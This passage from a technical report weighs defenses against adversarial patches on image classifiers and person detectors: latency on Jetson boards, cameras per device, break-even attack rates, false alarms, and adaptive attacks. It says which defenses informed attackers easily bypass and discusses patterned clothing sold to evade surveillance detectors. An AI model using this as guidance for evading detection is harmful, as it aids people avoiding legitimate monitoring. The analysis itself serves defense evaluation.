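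| Jetson Orin | ViT | 84.4% | 0.1% | 78.1% | 198 ms | 95 ms |
| Jetson Orin | YOLOv4 | 100% | 14.3% | 92.9% | 782 ms | not given |
| Orin Nano | ResNet-50 | 78.6% | 3.1% | 66.0% | 318 ms | 72 ms |
| Orin Nano | ViT | 84.0% | 0.1% | 78.1% | 316 ms | 92 ms |
| Orin Nano | YOLOv4 | 100% | 14.3% | 92.9% | 1,384 ms | not given |

Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe the loss of clean accuracy as minimal, but they appear to report clean accuracy only for the undefended model, so the size of the loss is unknown. PatchBlock selects a fixed share of the chunks in each image, so it alters part of every clean image. The loss may be small because PatchBlock keeps most of the information in those chunks.

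The PatchBlock paper describes the defense as suitable for real-time use because the CPU and GPU work in parallel. This can preserve throughput if the CPU processes several images at once, and the paper uses batches of two to four. Parallel processing doesn't shorten the wait for any single image, which has to go through PatchBlock before the model can start. On the Orin, PatchBlock and ResNet-50 together take 265 ms, more than four times as long as ResNet-50 alone. For person detection, PatchBlock alone takes long enough for a vehicle at 40 km/h to travel 8.7 m.

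PatchBlock took 0.32 seconds per image, compared with 1.13 for Jedi, and used an estimated 15.8 joules per batch, compared with 48.9. On a battery-powered camera, the difference in energy use may matter more than the delay.

Two details make the protection figures less certain. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that ViT with PatchBlock reached 72.9% accuracy on ImageNet against another patch, LAVAN, on the Orin but 83.2% on the Orin Nano. Both boards ran the same model, and although accuracy was measured on random samples of 1,000 images, sampling is unlikely to explain a ten-point gap. The YOLOv4 scores of 14.28% and 92.86% correspond almost exactly to 2 and 13 out of 14, so the test on INRIA-Person may have been very small.

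### How many cameras can share one device?

For surveillance, the main constraint is the number of video streams each device can handle. Caroli's master's thesis at the University of Bologna, *A Motion Gated Intrusion Detection Pipeline Using NVIDIA DeepStream on Jetson* (2026), uses a minimum of 12.5 frames per second per camera, a figure Caroli attributes to IEC 62676-4, the international guidelines for video surveillance. IEC's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* treats frame rate, like resolution and compression, as an aspect of image quality to plan for.

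NVIDIA's *Performance* page for DeepStream, its video-analysis software, lists speeds for the entire process from decoding the video to producing the results. PeopleNet, a person detector, processes 147 frames per second on a Jetson AGX Orin and 349 on the newer AGX Thor, including object tracking. The number of cameras is then

cameras = frames per second ÷ (12.5 × relative time).

The table is only a rough guide, because it assumes that the relative times measured with YOLO-small also apply to PeopleNet. It probably overstates the slowdown somewhat, since a defense doesn't slow down video decoding.

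| Defense | Cameras on AGX Orin | Cameras on AGX Thor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 27 |
| LGS | 10 | 25 |
| SAC | 2 | 4 |
| AdROD, continuous | 0 | 2 |
| ObjectSeeker | 0 | 0 |

An operator who adds SAC would need about six times as many devices for the same cameras. AdROD's on-demand mode could serve 11 cameras on the Orin while the defense is idle, but that would leave almost no capacity to handle an alarm. One camera under attack needs extra capacity equivalent to about 51 frames per second. Reserving enough for one alarm reduces the limit to seven cameras, and reserving enough for two reduces it to three.

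Larger shared devices handle this better. On the Thor, the on-demand mode could serve 27 cameras if it kept no capacity in reserve, 23 if it kept enough for one alarm, and 19 if it kept enough for two. But an attacker who made objects vanish in front of several cameras at once could still overload it.

These numbers depend as much on the undefended baseline as on the defense. NVIDIA's *DS Performance* page for another version of DeepStream lists 976 frames per second on the AGX Orin for an 8-bit PeopleNet model without a tracker, enough for 78 cameras. Lower precision could therefore free up time for a defense, but it can also reduce clean accuracy. Caroli found severe accuracy losses with 8-bit versions of YOLO, while 16-bit versions were faster and more accurate than 32-bit ones.

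### Defending selected frames

Little happens in front of most surveillance cameras. Caroli's system compares each frame with a running model of the background and skips detection if too few pixels have changed. When fewer than half of the frames contained motion, this was faster than running the detector on every frame. One Jetson Orin Nano Super, a $249 board, sustained eight streams above 12.5 frames per second with a medium-sized YOLO model.

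The same filter could decide when to run a patch defense. A patch that hides a person from a detector doesn't hide the moving pixels, and the filter contains no neural network for the patch to fool. If 10% of frames contain motion and AdROD's continuous mode runs only on those, the average drops from 13.11 to 1.3 detector passes per frame, plus the small amount of compute the filter uses. An AGX Orin could then serve about eight cameras instead of none.

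Motion usually comes in bursts, so some frames would have to wait in a queue. Ten seconds of continuous motion on one camera produces 125 frames, which would take about 11 seconds to process. A one-second delay is acceptable for a guard receiving an alert, but not for a vehicle that has to brake. If people walk past several cameras at once, the queue could grow to a minute or more. Someone who stands still for long enough may also become part of the background model and drop out of the analysis.

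Another option is to run the defense at fixed intervals. If each camera uses the undefended detector for most frames and AdROD's continuous mode once a second, the load is about 25 detector passes a second, and the Orin could serve five cameras. A person walking at 1.4 m/s takes about seven seconds to cross a 10 m view, so AdROD would check someone wearing a patch about seven times. The checks are not independent, because the person may look much the same each time. At 40 km/h, a vehicle travels 11 m between checks and could pass through the whole 8 m range of the outdoor patch without a check.

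### What is missing for surveillance

None of these studies tested a patch defense on several live surveillance streams. Wu and colleagues tested AdROD mainly on traffic scenes, Chattopadhyay and colleagues timed PatchBlock on individual images, and Caroli's eight-camera system had no patch defense. The camera counts above combine measurements from different models and boards, so an operator would need to confirm them on the device being used.

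The on-demand mode is especially uncertain indoors. On the road, the detector could usually find the sign before the patch took effect, but a person wearing a patch may enter through a door only a few metres from the camera. The detector might never find that person, so AdROD would have no lost track to trigger its extra detectors. In a crowded station, people also disappear suddenly behind pillars and each other, which could trigger the extra detectors many times an hour.

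At 12.5 frames per second, a camera records about 1.1 million frames a day. If ordinary scenes triggered the extra detectors once every 10,000 frames, each camera would have 108 false activations a day. Measuring the real rate would take many hours of ordinary footage from fixed cameras, by day and in infrared at night, and recordings of people wearing printed patches as they approach from different distances.

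## How common must attacks be for a defense to pay off?

A defense that lowers clean accuracy adds errors on ordinary images and prevents errors only on attacked ones. If attacks are rare enough, it adds more errors than it prevents, and the operator would get better results without it.

### The break-even rate

Let p be the share of images that contain a patch. The clean cost D is the number of points by which the defense lowers clean accuracy, and the gain G is the number of points by which it raises accuracy on attacked images. Over all images, the defense changes accuracy by

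pG − (1 − p)D.

This is zero at the break-even rate

p* = D / (D + G),

and the defense improves overall accuracy only if p is higher than p*.

PatchCleanser with ViT-B, for example, lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points and has a certified accuracy of 61.1%, so p* is 1.2/62.3, or 1.9%. To break even, 19,300 of every million images would have to contain a patch. PatchCleanser would correct the labels of about 11,800 of those and mislabel about 11,800 more clean images than the undefended model would.

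The formula gives every error the same weight and leaves out the compute a defense requires. It also assumes that installing a defense doesn't change how attackers behave. All the break-even rates here are this report's own calculations, mostly from accuracies given in earlier sections.

### Classifiers on ImageNet

The table uses Xiang and colleagues' figures for a patch covering 2% of the image. The gain from a defense is its certified accuracy, on the assumption that an undefended classifier gets every attacked image wrong. This assumption is nearly true, since in the PatchBlock tests a printed-style patch left ViT with 0.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 with 3%.

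| Defense | Undefended model | Clean cost (points) | Gain (points) | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, robust setting | ViT-B | 1.2 | 61.1 | 1.9% |
| PatchCleanser, efficient setting | ViT-B | 1.7 | 55.1 | 3.0% |
| PatchCURE, ViT14x2, k = 6 | ViT-B | 1.9 | 47.5 | 3.8% |
| PatchCURE, ViT14x2, k = 12 | ViT-B | 5.4 | 44.2 | 10.9% |
| Minority Reports | ViT-B | 9.4 | 74.3 | 11.2% |
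| PatchGuard | ResNet-50 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 49.5% |

The fastest PatchCURE processes 90 times as many images per second as PatchCleanser, but attacks have to be almost six times as common before PatchCURE improves accuracy. The original PatchGuard breaks even only when about half of all images are attacked. With the newer ViT14x2 network, its break-even rate falls to about 23%, measured against ViT-B.

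Minority Reports has the highest certified accuracy in the table, but its break-even rate is almost six times PatchCleanser's because its false alerts count as errors on clean images.

### Person detectors

For detectors, the best figures come from Zheng and colleagues' benchmark of eleven detectors. Break-even rates based on these figures are approximate, because AP over a mix of clean and attacked images is not exactly the weighted average of the clean and attacked scores.

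| Defense | Clean cost (points) | Gain (points) | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.00 | 30.1 | 0% |
| Ad-YOLO | 0.01 | 32.4 | 0.03% |
| NAPGuard | 0.02 | 45.2 | 0.04% |
| PAD | 1.29 | 45.4 | 2.8% |
| Z-Mask | 1.71 | 26.0 | 6.2% |
| NutNet | 3.29 | 45.8 | 6.7% |
| LGS | 6.06 | 40.8 | 12.9% |
| Jedi | 4.84 | 28.1 | 14.7% |
| DIFFender | 6.15 | 25.5 | 19.4% |

If a camera films people around the clock, NutNet's rate means 1.6 hours of attacked footage a day, and NAPGuard's means 38 seconds. The two defenses protect about equally well, so almost all of the difference comes from clean accuracy.

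The lowest break-even rates are the least certain, because a test on 1,000 images is too small to distinguish a 0.02-point drop in clean accuracy from a drop of a few tenths. If NAPGuard's true drop were 0.5 points, its break-even rate would be 1.1%.

The break-even rate also depends on the detector. With Mask R-CNN, NutNet breaks even when 1.9% of images are attacked, and with DDETR, when 8.8% are. With YOLOv7, it never breaks even, because it lowers AP on both clean and attacked images.

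Weaker attacks raise the break-even rate because they leave less for a defense to recover. Zheng and colleagues made most of their patches for the exact detector under test, and a shirt designed for another detector would usually do less damage. Natural-looking patches also do less damage. The dog-like GNAP patches lower the undefended AP only to 73.5%, and NutNet recovers just 7.0 points of the loss. If all attackers used GNAP, NutNet's break-even rate would be about 32%.

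### When an attacked miss matters more

Suppose an error on an attacked image does w times as much harm as one on a clean image. The break-even rate becomes

p* = D / (D + wG).

With w = 100, NutNet's rate falls from 6.7% to 0.07%, or about one person in 1,400. A user who gives errors under attack this much weight can reasonably accept losing several points of clean accuracy.

A safety-critical user has good reason to weight errors under attack more heavily than ordinary errors, because a patch tends to cause the same error in frame after frame. A vehicle can usually recover from one missed frame, but it may not recover from a full second of missed frames. If a detector misses a stop sign in 10% of ordinary frames, independently of one another, it misses the sign five times in a row only once in 100,000 attempts. In Wu and colleagues' outdoor test, the patch hid the sign in 78% of frames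 between 12 and 8 m. At that rate, and again assuming independence, five misses in a row would happen 29% of the time. In practice, ordinary misses also cluster, so the true difference is smaller.

The same argument can count against a defense. A pedestrian the vehicle misses because of a false alarm is in as much danger as one hidden by a patch. If a locator covers the same striped coat in every frame, the error it adds is as persistent as an attack, and a weight near 1 is fairer. Average clean accuracy doesn't show whether the errors a defense adds are brief or persistent, so an operator would have to measure how long the misses last on ordinary video.

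### Adding the cost of computing

SAC has a break-even rate of zero, but it still takes processor time. Suppose a million pictures show one person each, and one person in 1,000 wears a patch. If we treat AP as the share of people found, SAC would recover about 300 of the 1,000 people wearing patches. At 44 ms per picture, it would need about 12 hours of processor time, or two and a half minutes per recovered person.

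NAPGuard would recover about 450 people but lose 200 others because it slightly lowers accuracy on clean pictures. It takes 459 ms per picture, which comes to about 30 minutes of processing for each person gained on balance. If only one person in a million wore a patch, SAC would take about 40 hours of processing for each person recovered, and NAPGuard would lose more people than it recovered.

### False alarms per hour

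Some defenses raise an alert or start extra processing when they suspect a patch. A camera at 30 frames per second delivers 108,000 frames an hour, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce many alarms.

| Share of clean frames with a false alarm | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|
| 14.7% (alert-only PatchCURE on ImageNet, approximate) | 15,900 |
| 1.6% (DetectorGuard on COCO) | 1,730 |
| 0.1% | 108 |
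| 0.01% | 11 |
| 0.001% | 1 |

Standard test sets are too small to show that a defense raises few enough false alarms for a guard to monitor. A defense that raised none on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 0.006% (at 95% confidence), which is about six an hour on video. Three hours of ordinary video without a false alarm would be better evidence that the rate is below one an hour, but a longer test would be safer because neighbouring frames look alike.

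When attacks are rare, nearly every alarm is false. Suppose a defense raises an alarm on 90% of attacked frames and 0.1% of clean ones. If one frame in a million is attacked, about one alarm in 1,100 is real.

Requiring several alarms in a row reduces false alarms. If DetectorGuard's false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur less than once every two hours, and waiting for all three would add a delay of less than a tenth of a second. In practice, such runs would be more common because false alarms tend to come in bursts.

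The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the alarm triggers. In AdROD's on-demand mode, a false alarm only uses computing time, but if a vehicle brakes at every alarm, even one false alarm an hour is too many.

### Attackers who know the defense

As the gain under attack shrinks, the break-even rate rises towards 100%. The table shows what the rate would be on the person-detection benchmark if an adaptive attack removed half or nine tenths of the gain.

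| Defense | Full gain | Half the gain | A tenth of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | 0.04% | 0.09% | 0.4% |
| PAD | 2.8% | 5.4% | 22% |
| NutNet | 6.7% | 13% | 42% |
| LGS | 13% | 23% | 60% |

NAPGuard loses little accuracy on clean images, so its break-even attack rate stays low even when most of its protection is gone. The operator would still use the same amount of compute for a tenth of the benefit, so a low break-even rate alone is not a reason to install a defense.

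Adaptive attacks have caused drops in accuracy of this size. In 2020, Chiang and colleagues' attack on LGS cut accuracy to between 3% and 14%, depending on patch size, even with patches confined to the corners of the image. A similar attack using BPDA cut accuracy with digital watermarking from 45–56% to 5–13%. At 14% accuracy under attack, the break-even rate for LGS rises from about 7% to about 60%, given Naseer and colleagues' figures of a 4.6-point loss in clean accuracy and 11% undefended accuracy.

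Zheng and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on newer defenses in 2025. They found SAC easy to bypass and PAD largely unaffected. LGS was also fairly easy to bypass, because the attacker can make the patch smoother. DIFFender held up better than NutNet, since its random noise makes a patch harder to optimise. Z-Mask and Jedi were relatively robust because a patch that avoids extreme activations or high entropy is also weaker.

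PAD's result is less convincing than it looks. Zheng and colleagues optimised the patch directly against NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO, but they couldn't compute gradients through PAD's segmentation model, so they constrained the patch to resemble its surroundings instead. A more direct attack might do better, as BPDA did against watermarking.

The defenses that resisted attacks best in these tests all noticeably reduce clean accuracy, and three of them take more than a second per image. SAC barely reduces clean accuracy, but an informed attacker easily gets past it. An operator who expects such attackers therefore can't rely on the lowest break-even rates in the benchmark.

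Some attacks defeat SAC without being designed to. In Wu and colleagues' tests, four patch designs for stop signs succeeded exactly as often with SAC as without it. SAC also lowered clean accuracy there by 0.4 points, so it would not be worth using against those patches, however common they were. On traffic lights, however, SAC cut one patch's success rate from 44.3% to 5.7%, so its break-even attack rate is about 1%.

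AdROD lost little of its protection when Wu and colleagues attacked it adaptively. The attacker knew the original detector and the network that generates the new ones, but not the random noise used for each frame. The attack success rate on stop signs rose from 19.5% to 25.7% at worst. With a clean cost of 2.1 points and an undefended success rate of 72.8%, AdROD's break-even rate rises only from 3.8% to 4.3%. (This mixes average precision over 80 classes with results for one kind of sign, so it is rough.)

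The true worst case may be higher. The strongest patch was optimised against only two generated detectors. A patch optimised against ten succeeded only 15.3% of the time against AdROD and 22.2% against the undefended detector, far below the ordinary patch's 72.8%. The optimisation evidently failed to find a good patch, and a better method might succeed. Wu and colleagues also tried to make the generated detectors agree, so that AdROD would discard the hidden sign, but this weakened the attack.

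### Proved gains and measured gains

Adaptive attacks can't reduce a certified defense's gain below the proved value as long as the attacker stays within the threat model. If the undefended model fails on nearly all attacked images, PatchCleanser's 1.9% is close to an upper bound on its true break-even rate. For an empirical defense, the measured rate is closer to a lower bound, because a better attack can only reduce the gain and so raise the rate.

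The guarantee applies only within the threat model. If an operator sizes PatchCleanser's masks for a 32-pixel patch and the attacker prints one twice as wide, the defense has no proven benefit against that patch.

Certified detectors offer less benefit. ObjectSeeker with YOLOR on COCO lowers clean AP by 1.0 point and certifies 15.5% of objects when the patch is on the object. If the undefended detector missed every attacked object, the break-even attack rate would be about 6% for these patches, similar to NutNet's, and 2.4% for patches far from the object. In both cases, any overlapping box counts as a detection.

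### How often do patch attacks happen?

Nobody appears to have published a measured rate of patch attacks on deployed cameras. The nearest evidence concerns other machine-learning systems and suggests that the kinds of attacks researchers study are rare. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) describes an investigation of a working detector for phishing web pages. The investigation found small traces of adversarial inputs, none made with a published attack method. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The attackers were often researchers with no malicious intent.

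Both reviews predate a wave of publicity for patterned clothing in 2026. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports that Bill Swearingen, a security professional, tested a pattern on a car driven past a Flock surveillance camera during the Def Con conference. Swearingen said the test proved that the pattern works and that his patterns can defeat all 11 open-source detectors he tried. A test of one car does not establish a success rate or show how many people use such patterns.

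Swearingen also sells clothing through a crowdfunding campaign (ICTjournal, *Comment des T-shirts à motifs peuvent tromper la reconnaissance faciale*, 2026). According to rawveg's blog post *The Camouflage Hoodie* (2026), 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 by 4 September. If all of them lived in the United States and wore the clothing every day, about one American in 300,000 would be wearing it. NAPGuard's break-even rate is more than 100 times higher than that, and NutNet's is about 20,000 times higher. Even if misses under attack are weighted 100 times, NutNet's break-even rate is still about 200 times higher.

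A national average attack rate can be very misleading for a particular camera. If 20 people in a protest crowd of 1,000 wore the clothing, the rate there would be 2%. A burglar who wears a patch chooses the building and the time, and may prefer a building whose cameras have no defense. Installing a defense could then deter attacks, a benefit that accuracy figures don't include.

The clothing may also stop working even if no one deploys a patch defense. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) watched a shirt by the artist Simon Weckert hide its wearer from YOLO, but notes that many older designs failed as surveillance software improved. Weckert can't say whether the shirt works on the Berlin police cameras that prompted him to make it, because the police don't disclose their software. He plans to make a new pattern for every new version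 of YOLO.

Camera operators can't easily count attacks from their own records, since a successful hiding attack leaves nothing in the detector's output. They could run a locator such as NAPGuard on stored footage and have a person inspect every region it marks. At 459 ms per frame, processing a full day of footage from one camera would take almost two weeks, but sampling one frame per second would reduce that to about 11 hours. The count would still miss any patch the locator doesn't recognise.
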